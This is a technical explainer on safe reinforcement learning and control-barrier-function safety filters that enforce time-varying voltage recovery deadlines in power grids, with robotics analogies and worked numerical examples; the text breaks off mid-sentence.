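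The last column shows a more practical problem. Below the floor, the penalty shrinks as the violation gets worse, so a bus at 0.82 p.u. is penalized less than one at 0.85, and much less than a compliant bus at 0.91. The original reward counteracts this because it falls as the shortfall grows. Going from 0.85 to 0.82 adds 0.03 to the shortfall and removes 244 from the penalty, so the combined reward discourages the deeper dip only if the shortfall's weight is more than about 8,100 times the penalty's.

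One likely reason the method still worked in the tests is that, above the floor, the penalty keeps falling as the voltage rises. Training therefore favours shedding plenty of load early, which gets the voltage well above the floor before the floor jumps. A penalty that kept growing as the voltage fell further below the floor would avoid the reversed incentive, but the controller could still trade it off against other objectives.

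### What an average constraint allows

The Lagrangian method has a different weakness. Its formal constraint requires only that the expected value of f be at least zero, so successful runs can offset a failed one. Suppose a controller finishes nine simulations with a safety margin of +0.02 and a tenth with −0.1. The average is (9 × 0.02 − 0.1)/10 = +0.008, so the controller satisfies the constraint although it fails one time in ten.

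The doubling rule is stricter than the formula because it checks every simulation and would detect the failure in the tenth. But it responds only by increasing λ. A second controller with a margin of +0.005 in all ten simulations never fails, yet its average is lower than the first controller's. The safety term therefore ranks it below the controller that fails, and doubling λ doubles the difference between them.

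The same trade can happen within a single recovery, because the reward adds up f over time. At 0.85 p.u. just after the half-second deadline, f is −0.0325. At 1.0 p.u. after 1.5 seconds, it is +0.025, so 0.13 seconds of normal voltage later on offsets a tenth of a second of violation. In the final interval, f also peaks at 1.225 p.u. and is three times as high at 1.2 p.u. as at 1.0 p.u. The safety term thus rewards overvoltage, and the main thing discouraging it is the penalty for shedding load.

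Bui, Das and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Techniques in Smart Grid Applications*, distinguish problems that limit the expected total of some cost over a whole run from problems that impose a hard limit at every step. The Lagrangian formula addresses the first kind, but a voltage recovery criterion is of the second. They report that Lagrangian methods give good results in practice but that the multipliers need careful tuning.

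A chance constraint is a compromise between the two, since it limits the probability of failure instead of the average margin. With a limit of 1%, a controller that fails in one of ten equally likely cases is unacceptable, however well it does in the other nine. Su, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained an emergency controller for small self-contained grids this way in *Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Transient Stability Control for Islanded Microgrids With Topology Reconfiguration*. To save time, they replaced the grid simulator with a statistical model that predicts a probability distribution for the grid's stability. The constraint is only as reliable as that model's estimate of rare failures, and any limit above zero still allows some failures.

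### Load shedding with predicted motor stalls

*Real-Time Adaptive Corrective Control of Short-Term Voltage Stability* (Tapia Suárez, Colomé and Rueda Torres, 2025) later tested learned load shedding on far more faults, with 10,000 disturbances simulated on a version of the 39-bus grid and 2,000 kept for testing. Its networks were trained on labelled examples instead of a reward. One network predicts whether the grid will stay stable, lose stability because generators fall out of step, or collapse because motors stall. Another predicts which motors are responsible. The scheme disconnects those motors only if the first network predicts a motor-driven collapse and the second identifies at least one motor.

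To produce the labels, the researchers ranked the motors in each simulated collapse by how much they had slowed. They disconnected the one that had slowed most and reran the simulation, then disconnected the next one as well, and so on until the grid survived. In the unstable test cases, the second network identified exactly the right motors 97.6% of the time, and disconnecting the motors it identified was enough to save the grid 98.6% of the time. Its inputs include the motors' speeds, estimated from measurements, which are part of the state that voltage readings don't capture.

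In one case, the learned scheme stabilised the grid by shedding 1.32% of the load, while conventional relays shed 10%. In another, the generators were falling out of step and load shedding could not help. The learned scheme correctly shed no load, while the relays shed 25%.

None of this guarantees that voltages will recover by a deadline. The researchers counted a grid as stable if its generators stayed within 180 degrees of the reference generator during a five-second window, and they left delayed voltage recovery for future work. In one of the errors they examined, the first network predicted a collapse, but the second found no critical motors, so the scheme stayed inactive. This was correct by their definition because the grid eventually stabilised, but some voltages recovered slowly, which the recovery criterion is meant to prevent.

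The timing is also tight. The networks need 0.14 seconds of data from the start of the fault, and computation, communication and switching can take another 0.26 seconds. If the fault lasts 0.1 seconds, the load may disconnect as late as 0.3 seconds after clearance, just 0.03 seconds before the voltage has to reach 0.8 p.u.

### Networks that cannot destabilise the grid

Another approach restricts the network's structure so that the controller has a desired property for any setting of its weights. Training can then make the controller better or worse, but it can't remove the property.

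Feng, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Real-Time Voltage Control*, did this for local distribution grids. Their controllers change the reactive power of inverters, which supports voltage without delivering net energy, rather than shedding load. Each controller reads only the voltage at its own bus. Its network is monotone, with output falling as voltage rises, so it always pushes harder against a larger deviation. The steepness of the response also has a limit that depends on the time between samples, because a controller that reacts too strongly to an old measurement can overshoot.

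The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to stored energy that never increases while the controller is running. The controller doesn't require the values of each line's resistance and reactance, but the proof assumes that they are positive and that voltage responds linearly to reactive power. In tests on standard distribution grids, the method shortened recovery by 23.6% on average compared with a linear controller, and ordinary reinforcement learning often failed to stabilise the voltage.

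The guarantee covers only eventual recovery. Feng and colleagues call a controller stable if the distance between the voltage and its acceptable range approaches zero as time goes to infinity. A controller that closes 10% of the remaining gap to 1.0 p.u. at each step is stable in this sense, and so is one that closes 1%. If the voltage starts at 0.80 p.u. and the controllers act every 0.1 seconds, the first brings it to 0.95 p.u. after 1.4 seconds and the second after 13.8 seconds. At the half-second deadline, even the first has raised it to only 0.88 p.u.

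A guaranteed speed of recovery would be more useful. *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) limits how sharply each controller's output can change with its input, and proves exponential stability, which means that the deviation at time t is at most Me^(−αt) times its initial size. If M and α are known, this bound can be compared with a deadline. For example, if the voltage starts 0.2 p.u. below nominal and must be within 0.1 p.u. of it after half a second, α must be at least 1.4 per second when M = 1, or 3.6 when M = 3, which allows the deviation to grow at first. However, the paper chooses its limits to leave training as much freedom as possible, not to achieve a required rate.

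*Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) relaxes the restriction on each bus. Controllers that can exchange measurements only need to be monotone collectively, which permits more kinds of response. The constraint still concerns stability and doesn't include a deadline.

These results also don't transfer directly to a grid full of stalled motors. Feng and colleagues assume that everything affecting voltage apart from the controllers stays constant during the recovery, but the effect of stalling motors changes while the controller is working.

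### Output layers that permit only safe actions

An invariant set limits the system's state at every step, whereas stability concerns where the system ends up. *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems* (Tabas and Zhang, 2021) builds such a set into a controller for grid frequency.

The method starts with a linear model of the grid and a bounded set of possible disturbances. An optimisation program finds a set of states S inside the safety limits, together with a simple linear controller that keeps the system in S under any of these disturbances. Many actions other than the controller's may be just as safe, so for each state in S the method computes all the actions that would keep the next state in S under every disturbance in the bounded set.

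The neural network then selects one of these actions. Its raw output is a number between −1 and 1 for each actuator, and a formula called a gauge map stretches that range to fit the safe actions. Suppose there is one actuator, the safe actions run from −2 to 6, and the linear controller would choose 1. A raw output of 0 gives 1, an output of 1 gives 6, and an output of −1 gives −2. An output of 0.5 gives 3.5, halfway from 1 to 6. The network can't select anything outside the safe range, even before training. Because the map is a direct formula, the network doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem at each step.

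Tabas and Zhang tested this on a nine-bus grid in which generator angles had to stay within 0.1 radians. The controller stayed inside the limit throughout training and testing, and did better than the linear controller on the control objective. For comparison, they trained a second network with an ordinary penalty for violations. It broke the limit early in training, stopped doing so later, and then broke it again in a test with new disturbances. The penalty's weight was also hard to set, because too low a weight does little to discourage violations and too high a weight may keep training from converging.

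The guarantee applies at every time step, but only to a system that starts inside a fixed set. After a short circuit, the voltage starts outside the range it eventually has to reach, so a guarantee based on a fixed set of normal voltages doesn't cover the recovery.

The same idea could enforce a deadline if the set changed over time. In the earlier model, voltage can rise by at most 0.2 p.u. per second. Suppose it is 0.85 p.u. at 0.2 seconds. The lowest viable voltage at 0.3 seconds is 0.86 p.u., so the voltage must rise at between 0.1 and 0.2 p.u. per second until then. An output layer could restrict the network to that range. If the voltage were 0.84 p.u. instead, only the maximum rate would be safe, and at 0.83 p.u. no action would be safe. Such a controller would meet every deadline from any viable starting point, provided the model was right.

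That condition is hard to satisfy after a fault. Tabas and Zhang's method has to treat nonlinear behaviour as an extra disturbance, and stalling motors are strongly nonlinear. If the disturbance set is large enough to cover their behaviour, there may be no invariant set. Breakers also change the layout of the grid when they disconnect a faulty line, and Tabas and Zhang leave such changes to future work.

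### An electric drive with a tracking guarantee

A more recent design adds a neural network to an existing controller. *Resilient AFE Drive Control using Neural Networks with Tracking Guarantees* (Kirsch, Arghir and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a large industrial motor drive. The drive converts alternating current from the grid to direct current at 5,000 volts, which supplies the motor. If one of the grid's three phases fails, the DC voltage can drop far enough to trigger a shutdown.

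Conventional controllers keep the voltage at its target in normal operation, and the network adds a correction during faults. A copy of the drive's equations predicts the state, and comparing this prediction with the measured state gives an estimate of the disturbance. The network multiplies the outputs of its two parts. One output must die away once the disturbance does, and the other always stays within fixed limits, so their product also dies away and only the conventional controllers still act on the drive. This holds for any weights that training produces, as long as there are finitely many faults of finite length and the conventional controllers reach their targets on their own.

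The guarantee covers the eventual return to the targets, but not how long that takes or how far the voltage sags in the meantime. The requirement to stay within 2.5% of 5,000 volts appears only in training, as a penalty. This penalty is zero inside the band and grows with the square of any excess, whereas the load-shedding penalty does not grow as a violation gets worse.

The researchers trained the network on 300 simulated voltage drops on one phase, each lasting about 0.3 seconds. They then tested it on a complete loss of that phase for 0.6 seconds, followed by a 60% drop for 0.4 seconds. Without the network, the DC voltage fell below 4,800 volts and spent more than 0.3 seconds outside the band during the first fault, long enough to trigger a shutdown. With the network, the voltage never fell below the lower limit of 4,875 volts. The grid current briefly exceeded its own limit, by an amount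 the researchers considered harmless. Every fault in training and testing was on the same phase, and the researchers leave other fault types to future work.

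## How does a run-time filter keep a system inside a moving safe set?

A safety filter is a layer between a learned controller and the actuators. At each step the network proposes an action. The filter passes a safe action on unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe alternative. Engineers can retrain the network without redesigning the filter, because the filter doesn't use the network's weights. The filter needs a model of how the system responds to control, and a test for whether an action is safe in the present state. The usual test comes from a control barrier function, which limits how quickly the system may approach the edge of the safe set.

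### The barrier condition

Most of the theory covers systems of the form

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u,

where f(x) is how the state would change without control and g(x) is how strongly the action u pushes on each part of the state. The safe set C(t) still contains the states with h(x,t) ≥ 0. Along the system's path, h changes both because the state moves and because the bound does:

dh/dt = ∂h/∂t + ∇h · (f(x) + g(x)u).

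The term ∂h/∂t is the rate at which h would change if the state stood still, and ∇h lists how sensitive h is to each state variable. *Distance-Certified Safe Control in Unknown Environments via Spatio-Temporal Composition of Gaussian Processes* (2026) gives the standard condition for a moving set. At every moment and in every safe state, some permitted action must achieve

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is a function that is zero at zero and increases from there. The simplest choice is α(h) = kh, with k a positive constant.

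The condition dh/dt + kh ≥ 0 keeps the system inside the set because it means that e^(kt)h, whose rate of change is e^(kt)(dh/dt + kh), never decreases. So h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−kt), which can shrink towards zero but can't become negative if h(0) wasn't. With k = 5 per second, a margin of 0.02 now leaves at least 0.0016 half a second later. As *Exact-Time Safety Recovery using Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions with Optimal Barrier Tracking* (2026) notes, this argument works only if the system starts inside the set. A voltage that starts below its floor needs a different condition.

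At the edge of the set, where h = 0, the condition becomes dh/dt ≥ 0, which means the state must move inwards at least as fast as the edge does. In *Algebraic Characterization of Time-Varying Set Invariance*, Alaoui, Wafo Wembe and Saoud (2026) proved that, under mild regularity conditions, this edge requirement is both necessary and sufficient for a closed loop to stay in a moving set. They used the earlier method of adding a clock to the state. Because the edge requirement is sufficient, the requirement away from the edge is a design choice. Without it, a filter would do nothing until the system reached the edge and would then have to correct it abruptly. The smaller k is, the earlier and more gently the filter intervenes.

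### The smallest change to the learned action

Many actions usually satisfy the condition. The filter picks the one closest to the network's proposal by solving a small optimisation problem at every step:

```
minimise    |u − u_net|²
subject to  ∂h/∂t + ∇h · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h)
            u within the actuators' limits
```

This is a quadratic program, because the quantity being minimized is a square and the barrier condition is linear in u. If the actuator limits are also linear, as they usually are, a computer can solve it quickly enough for real-time control. Ames, Xu and colleagues developed the approach with cars in mind in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016). Their program combined barrier conditions with a second set of constraints for achieving the control objective. In a safety filter, the network's proposal replaces that second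 set.

With several actuators, the filter puts most of the correction where it has the most effect. Suppose one unit of load shedding at substation A raises the voltage twice as fast as one unit at B, so that dV/dt = 2u_A + u_B, and the network's proposal falls 0.1 p.u. per second short of the required rate. The correction with the smallest sum of squares adds 0.04 at A and 0.02 at B. A designer who wants to protect a hospital near A can put a higher weight on changes there.

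Solving one optimization problem for a whole grid requires a central computer and a model. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, started with a central filter that solves such a problem to keep grid frequency between fixed limits after generation and demand fall out of balance. From it they derived approximate filters that each inverter can run on its own, using local estimates of the frequency and its rate of change, and tested them on a detailed model of the 39-bus grid. The central filter keeps the frequency inside the limits, at least in the simplified model it is based on. The local filters may let it go outside them, and the researchers derived bounds on how far.

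### Why a step gives the filter no warning

Take the simple model in which the controller sets the rate at which voltage rises, dV/dt = u, with u at most 0.2 p.u. per second. With h = V − ℓ(t), where ℓ is the voltage floor, the barrier condition becomes

u ≥ dℓ/dt − k(V − ℓ).

The filter applies the larger of the network's proposal and the right-hand side.

Suppose the voltage is 0.82 p.u. when the fault clears and the network keeps outputting u = 0. Under the original staircase, dℓ/dt is zero everywhere except at the steps, where it doesn't exist. The right-hand side is therefore never positive before the half-second deadline, and the filter passes each u = 0 unchanged. The voltage stays at 0.82 p.u. until the floor jumps to 0.90 p.u., when the filter first registers a violation, of 0.08 p.u. The condition contains no future values of the bound, so a coming deadline can affect the filter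 only through the bound's slope.

Replacing the step with a ramp gives the filter a slope to work with, but it can still start too late. A ramp from 0.8 to 0.9 p.u. between 0.33 and 0.5 seconds rises at 0.1/0.17 = 0.59 p.u. per second. A voltage on that ramp would have to climb nearly three times as fast as it can. Spreading the same rise over the whole half-second gives

ℓ(t) = 0.80 + 0.2t,

whose slope is exactly 0.2. With k = 5, the filter now overrides the network from the start:

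| Time since clearance | Floor used by the filter | Voltage | Network's proposal | Filter's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.800 | 0.820 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 s | 0.820 | 0.832 | 0 | 0.139 |
| 0.2 s | 0.840 | 0.847 | 0 | 0.163 |
| 0.4 s | 0.880 | 0.883 | 0 | 0.186 |
| 0.5 s | 0.900 | 0.902 | 0 | 0.192 |

The voltage is just above 0.90 p.u. at the deadline, although the network never did anything to raise it.

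This ramp is also the lowest viable voltage for the half-second deadline, computed earlier, so the voltage can stay above it. Das and colleagues call a function a *candidate* barrier if a continuous path can stay in its safe set, and a *valid* barrier if the system's own controls can satisfy the condition there. The steep ramp is only a candidate, because a continuous path can follow it but the voltage can't.

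The full floor stays at 0.90 p.u. until 1.25 seconds, then rises at 0.2 p.u. per second to 0.95 p.u. at 1.5 seconds. Its slope changes but its value never jumps, so the proof applies to each straight piece, and the voltage at the end of one piece is a safe start for the next. *STL-GCS* (2026), a planning method for robots, also proves safety separately for each interval between switches.

### When no permitted action is enough

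The quadratic program may have no solution, either because the barrier condition requires more than the actuators can deliver or because two barrier conditions conflict. The controller's behavior then depends on the software, and the safety guarantee no longer applies.

Overestimating control authority leads to this situation in a way that is easy to miss. Suppose the voltage starts at 0.83 p.u. and can rise by only 0.15 p.u. per second, but the designer assumed 0.2 and used the ramp above. Full effort from the start would raise the voltage in time, to 0.905 at half a second. If the network again proposes to wait, the filter at first requires a rise of only 0.05 p.u. per second, because the margin looks comfortable. After 0.22 seconds it requires more than 0.15, and the program has no solution from then on. Because the filter intervened as little as possible early on, even full effort for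 the remaining time brings the voltage to only 0.896.

For some systems, designers can ensure in advance that the filter's optimization problem has a solution. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, derived linear-programming tests that certify a region where this holds. The tests apply to linear systems with linear safety functions, and the examples include an aircraft. *Predictive Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions and its Application to Time-Varying Constraints* (2025) presents a more general method, which computes the barrier's value at a state by solving an optimal control problem over a finite horizon. This problem includes the actuator limits, so the barrier accounts for where the system can still go. To use the method, the designer must already know part of a control-invariant set.

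### Actions that work through intermediate states

In the voltage model, the action appears directly in dh/dt, but often it doesn't. When a robot drives at a wall, for example, the protected quantity is its distance d from the wall, and braking affects d only by changing the speed v. With h = d, dh/dt = −v, which contains no braking term, so no action can affect whether the barrier condition holds at that instant.

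*Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (2019) defines the relative degree of h as the number of times one has to differentiate it before the control appears. It is one for the simple voltage model and two for the robot. The standard remedy is to build a second function from the first,

ψ = dh/dt + k₁h,

and to impose a barrier condition on ψ instead. If ψ stays nonnegative, then dh/dt ≥ −k₁h, which is the original condition, so h stays nonnegative as well. For a relative degree of three, one repeats the step.

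For the robot, ψ = k₁d − v, so the extra condition is a speed limit that falls as the wall gets nearer. Working through the derivative gives the braking b that the filter must apply:

b ≥ (k₁ + k₂)v − k₁k₂d.

With both constants equal to 1 per second, a robot two metres from the wall at 2 m/s must brake at 2 m/s², its maximum in the earlier example. A robot four metres away at 4 m/s also satisfies the speed limit, but the formula requires it to brake at 4 m/s², so the program has no solution. Braking at 2 m/s² would still stop the robot exactly at the wall.

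The filter can also reject states that are safe. At two metres and 2.5 m/s, the robot could stop in about 1.6 metres, but it exceeds the speed limit of 2 m/s. As *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains, the method keeps the system only in the overlap of the sets h ≥ 0 and ψ ≥ 0. The system therefore has to start at an acceptable speed as well as within the original bound.

The same restriction applies to voltage if the controller can't set the rate of rise directly and can only change it gradually. At 0.82 p.u. on the ramp, with k₁ = 5, the voltage must already be climbing at 0.1 p.u. per second when the fault clears, so a flat voltage fails the condition from the start. Corners in the floor also become a problem again. At 1.25 seconds the slope of the floor goes from 0 to 0.2, and ψ, which contains that slope, immediately drops by 0.2. As with the original step, the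 filter doesn't account for the corner in advance, so a designer has to round off the corners by starting each rise earlier.

The construction doesn't always work. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) gives an example in which the control loses its influence on the second derivative at one value of the state, and no choice of α functions satisfies the condition there.

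### From temporal logic to barrier functions

The ramp was easy to write by hand because the requirement was a single curve. For requirements in signal temporal logic, the standard translation comes from a 2019 paper by Lars Lindemann and Dimos Dimarogonas. *Barrier Function-based Collaborative Control of Multiple Robots under Signal Temporal Logic Tasks* (Lindemann and Dimarogonas, 2021) restates it and extends it to teams of robots.

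The idea is to choose a barrier b(x,t) that lies at or below the requirement's own margin h(x) when the requirement applies. For "always[a,b]" it must do so throughout the window, and for "eventually[a,b]" at one moment or more. If the filter then keeps b nonnegative, h is nonnegative whenever it has to be. A common form, described in the review *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), is

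b(x,t) = h(x) + γ(t),

where γ is an allowance that starts large enough to include the initial state and runs out by the deadline. For "always at least 0.90 p.u. from 0.5 seconds", h is V − 0.90. An allowance of γ(t) = 0.1 − 0.2t up to the deadline and zero afterwards reproduces the ramp.

Lindemann and Dimarogonas switched from exponential to linear allowances in their 2021 version, partly because linear ones are less likely to push the actuators to their limits. For example, the smooth voltage curve from earlier has an exponential allowance, so it climbs most steeply at the start. A linear allowance would spread the climb evenly.

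Each line of the recovery criterion gets its own barrier, active from the moment the fault clears:

| Requirement | Floor before the window opens | Floor during the window |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.70 p.u. from 0 s | – | 0.70 |
| At least 0.80 p.u. from 0.33 s | 0.734 + 0.2t | 0.80 |
| At least 0.90 p.u. from 0.5 s | 0.80 + 0.2t | 0.90 |
| At least 0.95 p.u. from 1.5 s | 0.65 + 0.2t | 0.95 |

The voltage has to stay above the highest of the four. To express that with one differentiable function, Lindemann and Dimarogonas use a smooth approximation of the minimum,

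b = −(1/η) ln(e^(−ηb₁) + e^(−ηb₂) + …).

The approximation b never exceeds the true minimum, so b ≥ 0 guarantees that every barrier is nonnegative. It also makes the filter somewhat more cautious than necessary, by an amount that depends on η. If two barriers both equal 0.02 p.u., the formula gives 0.006 with η = 50 but −0.049 with η = 10, so the filter with η = 10 would treat a safe voltage as unsafe.

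The method drops each barrier when its window closes. This can only enlarge the safe set, so a state inside the set stays inside, and the proof can treat each interval between switches separately. All four barriers must therefore be active from clearance. If the designer instead switched from the 0.80 barrier to the 0.90 barrier at half a second, the set would shrink, which the proof doesn't cover.

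Lindemann and Dimarogonas also allow for unknown disturbances of limited size. If an unmodeled disturbance could lower the voltage by up to 0.05 p.u. per second, the filter adds 0.05 to the rate it requires. The ramp can then rise by at most 0.15 p.u. per second, so it has to start at 0.825 p.u. instead of 0.80.

Their construction assumes that each robot's actuators can push every part of its state in any direction, which is true of the three omnidirectional robots in their experiment. But a grid has far more state variables than load-shedding points, so a designer must study the grid's dynamics to choose the allowances.

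### Tubes for the full logic

The 2021 rules cover "always", "eventually" and "until", joined by "and". They don't cover "or", or one temporal operator inside another, as in "eventually reach the region and then stay for five seconds". The spatiotemporal tubes of Das and colleagues do. Once their search has found a tube with centre c(t) and radius r(t), the barrier follows directly:

b(x,t) = 1 − |x − c(t)|²/r(t)².

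It equals 1 at the centre and zero on the wall, and the usual quadratic program keeps the robot inside.

Das and colleagues compared computation times on a task that required a robot to visit two regions within ten seconds, stay five seconds in each and avoid a third. Their tube method took 0.5 seconds. Mixed-integer programming, which handles the logical choices as yes-or-no variables, took 46 seconds, and a method that repeatedly re-plans took 52. Lindemann and Dimarogonas's earlier barrier method can't express that task. On a simpler version without the five-second stays, it took 3.8 seconds and the tube method took 0.4. A method based on shrinking performance funnels took 0.14 seconds on the simpler task, but it too covers only part of the logic.

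The search for a tube ignores actuator limits, which the researchers leave to future work. If a tube's centre moves at 1 m/s while its radius shrinks at 0.5 m/s, a robot at the trailing wall has to move at 1.5 m/s to stay inside. As with the voltage on the steep ramp, the tube satisfies the formula, but a slower robot can't follow it.

### A barrier without a clock

All these barriers depend on a correct clock. If the recovery timer starts 0.1 seconds late, the ramp is 0.02 p.u. too low throughout, and the filter may accept 0.88 p.u. at the half-second deadline.

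*Time-Invariant Control Barrier Functions for Bounded STL Safety* (Malik, 2026) removes the need for a clock for one kind of requirement, "always safe for the next τ seconds", by converting the time window into extra distance. For example, two robots that can each move at 1 m/s approach each other at up to 2 m/s. To be sure of staying at least one metre apart for the next 0.35 seconds, they need a gap of 1 + 2 × 0.35 = 1.7 metres now. The filter enforces 1.7 metres as a fixed limit, so clock errors can't affect it.

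In one simulation, Malik set a robot's clock back by 0.9 seconds in mid-manoeuvre. The robots collided under a time-varying barrier and passed safely under a fixed one. In 30 runs with random communication delays of 0.1 to 0.5 seconds, the average minimum gap was about 0.78 metres with the time-varying barrier and about 1.5 metres with the fixed one. Part of that difference comes from the barriers themselves rather than the clocks. The time-varying barrier relaxes from 1.7 metres to 1 metre over the first 0.35 seconds, while the fixed one never relaxes and so keeps the robots further apart.

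The general theorem's formula for the required margin also has no solution under the theorem's own assumptions. The formula integrates 1/α(s) from zero up to the margin, where α bounds how fast any action could reduce h. Malik assumes that α is zero at the edge and changes smoothly enough there (is Lipschitz), which makes the integral infinite for every positive margin. The assumption also means that no action could push the system over the edge, even without a margin. The robot example avoids this problem because it uses a constant closing speed, which isn't zero at the edge.

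In any case, the method doesn't suit voltage recovery, because it only preserves a condition that already holds.

### Training with the filter inside the network

A filter added after training can make a good controller perform worse, because the filter changes some of the actions that the network learned to apply directly to the system. The filter's constants also need tuning, and a poor choice makes the filter overcautious or leaves its quadratic program without a solution. BarrierNet, an earlier design, addresses both problems by making the quadratic program the network's last layer. The program's solution is differentiable, so training can adjust everything that feeds into it, including the constants in the barrier conditions.

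Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet*, extended this to bounds that change with time. Their controller has three parts:

- **InitNet** runs once, at the start. From the initial state it chooses how quickly each allowance γ(t) runs out, along with starting values for the constants k.
- **RefNet** proposes an action at every step.
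- **The BarrierNet layer** adjusts the constants to the current state and solves the quadratic program for the final action.

The allowance is linear for "eventually" requirements and exponential for "always" requirements. InitNet's output layer restricts the network's outputs so that each allowance runs out in time and the barriers don't conflict at a deadline.

To train the networks, the researchers simulate the controller from random starting states and score each run. The score combines the robustness of the task formula, compliance with actuator limits, and a margin that indicates whether the quadratic program still has a solution. They then backpropagate this score's gradient through the simulated run, the quadratic program and all three networks.

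The main test was a simulated robot steered by acceleration, so the relative degree was two. It had to reach one region within two seconds and a second between two and five seconds while avoiding two obstacles. The researchers compared versions of the controller over 500 rounds of training:

| Version | Best robustness (approx.) | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Constants fixed during a run | 0.45 | Several test paths crossed an obstacle |
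| Constants that vary during a run | 0.6 | Broke actuator limits in some training rounds |
| Varying constants and feasibility score | 0.7 | Robustness positive throughout training |

An ordinary network without the final layer also sent several paths through the obstacle. A filter with randomly chosen constants and no learning reached the first region but missed the second. After training, all ten test paths of both versions with varying constants met the whole specification, as did ten more paths with a robot that steers more like a car.

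The version in the first row had failures even though it has barrier conditions too. The theory assumes continuous control, but the controller updated its action every 0.1 seconds. Liu and colleagues leave the effects of sampling to future work.

The guarantee that the specification holds also depends on the quadratic program always having a solution, which the score encourages but doesn't enforce. Liu and colleagues prove that while the margin is positive, a large enough constant makes the program solvable at that instant. The voltage example shows how little this may help. On the steep ramp, with a margin of 0.01 p.u., raising k to 39 brings the required rate down to the available 0.2 p.u. per second. But the ramp still gains on the voltage by 0.39 p.u. per second, so the margin is gone 0.026 seconds later, and then no constant helps. The proof applies only while the margin stays positive,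 and whether it can stay positive depends on the actuators and the shape of the bound.

### Learning behind a shield

Liu and colleagues train with a model of the system in a simulator, where a violation does no harm. But a real robot that learns by reinforcement learning has to meet its deadlines from the first episode, before it has learned anything. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) uses a filter as a shield while the robot learns. The reward covers only the robot's main job, and the filter handles the timed tasks.

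One kind of barrier measures the time left before a deadline minus the longest the journey could take. Suppose a robot must reach a charging station 20 metres away within 40 steps. The robot covers one metre per step, but disturbances can slow it by up to 0.1 metres per step, and the station can move away by up to 0.2 metres per step. In the worst case, the robot has to cover 20 + 0.2 × 40 = 28 metres at 0.9 metres per step, which takes about 31 steps and leaves about nine to spare. For a series of targets, the calculation adds the worst-case journeys between them, and the filter acts on the deadline with the least time to spare.

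The voltage ramp, 0.80 + 0.2t, is the same barrier expressed in voltage instead of time. At t = 0, a voltage of 0.82 p.u. needs 0.4 seconds to reach 0.90 p.u., which leaves 0.1 seconds to spare before the deadline at 0.5 seconds. The time to spare is zero exactly when the voltage is on the ramp.

At each step, the quadratic program finds the smallest correction to the learner's action. The learning algorithm stores the corrected action with its result, so it learns from what the robot actually did. To ensure the program always has a solution, Yüksel and colleagues let it relax the barrier condition by a heavily penalized amount ε.

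They tested the method in two simulations, each with episodes of 300 steps:

| | One recurring task | Three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Visit one of two moving chargers in every 90-step window | Reach and stay at two randomly moving targets in set windows, and visit a charger in every 110-step window |
| Task satisfaction during learning | 99.56% | 95.2% |
| Reward | Lower than without the tasks | Lower still |

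The rewards fell because every trip to a charger or target takes the robot away from the area where it earns them.

Most of the failures were late arrivals. Yüksel and colleagues prove that with α(b) = kb, the time to spare never falls below −ε/k. For example, if ε is 1 and k is 0.5, the robot is at most two steps late. But the program chooses ε as it runs, so the designer doesn't know the limit in advance. A robot can usually carry on after reaching its charger two steps late, but a voltage that reaches 0.90 p.u. a tenth of a second late violates the recovery criterion.

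The calculation of time to spare also assumes that the robot can immediately move at full speed in any direction. For machines that must turn or accelerate first, the researchers suggest adding the time this takes, but they leave the full analysis to others. A grid would need a similar worst-case estimate of how long voltage takes to recover, which depends on how many motors have stalled.

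## How can a filter force a return to safety by a deadline?

A barrier filter's guarantee covers only systems that start safe, but a recovery window begins when the system is already violating its bound. The ramps in the previous section dealt with this by lowering the floor at first. However, the designer fixed those ramps in advance, and a voltage that starts below the ramp has no guarantee.

Suppose a fault leaves the voltage V at 0.75 p.u. and it must reach 0.90 p.u. within half a second. With h = V − 0.90, h starts at −0.15. The standard condition, dh/dt ≥ −kh, still requires the voltage to rise, because −kh is positive when h is negative. But the required rate shrinks in proportion to the remaining shortfall, so the voltage can approach 0.90 p.u. forever without reaching it. With k = 5 per second, it may still be at 0.888 p.u. at the deadline. A larger k leaves a smaller shortfall but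 requires a faster initial rise. Even k = 5 requires 0.75 p.u. per second at first, and the actuators in this example can deliver only 0.2 p.u. per second.

### Arriving in finite time

One remedy is to aim past the target. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-time Convergent Control Barrier Functions with Feasibility Guarantees*, replace h with h − r, where r is a positive margin, and keep the standard condition. The system then approaches the stricter target only in the limit, but it crosses the real one on the way. They prove that it does so by time T if

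r ≥ (r − h(0))e^(−kT).

In the example, r = 0.05 sets the target at 0.95 p.u., and k = 2.8 is enough to pass 0.90 p.u. within half a second. The filter then requires a starting rate of 0.56 p.u. per second. A higher target allows a smaller k and a gentler start, but no choice of r brings the starting rate below 0.3 p.u. per second, the average needed to gain 0.15 p.u. in half a second.

Finite-time methods change the shape of the condition instead. While h is negative, they require

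dh/dt ≥ p|h|^q, with q between 0 and 1.

*Continuous Reachability Task Transition Using Control Barrier Functions* (2020) uses a condition of this kind to drive robots into target regions. The required rate falls more slowly than the shortfall does, so the system reaches the target within |h(0)|^(1−q)/(p(1−q)) seconds. For q = ½, a deadline of half a second needs p = 1.55 and a starting rate of 0.6 p.u. per second. However, the required rate changes infinitely steeply at the boundary, which can make the control action chatter there. Li and colleagues avoid this because their condition has no such steep change at h = 0.

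The finite-time bound grows with the initial violation, which is a problem if nobody knows how deep the next dip will be. Fixed-time methods add a second term that dominates far from the target. If e is the shortfall, it must shrink at a rate of at least

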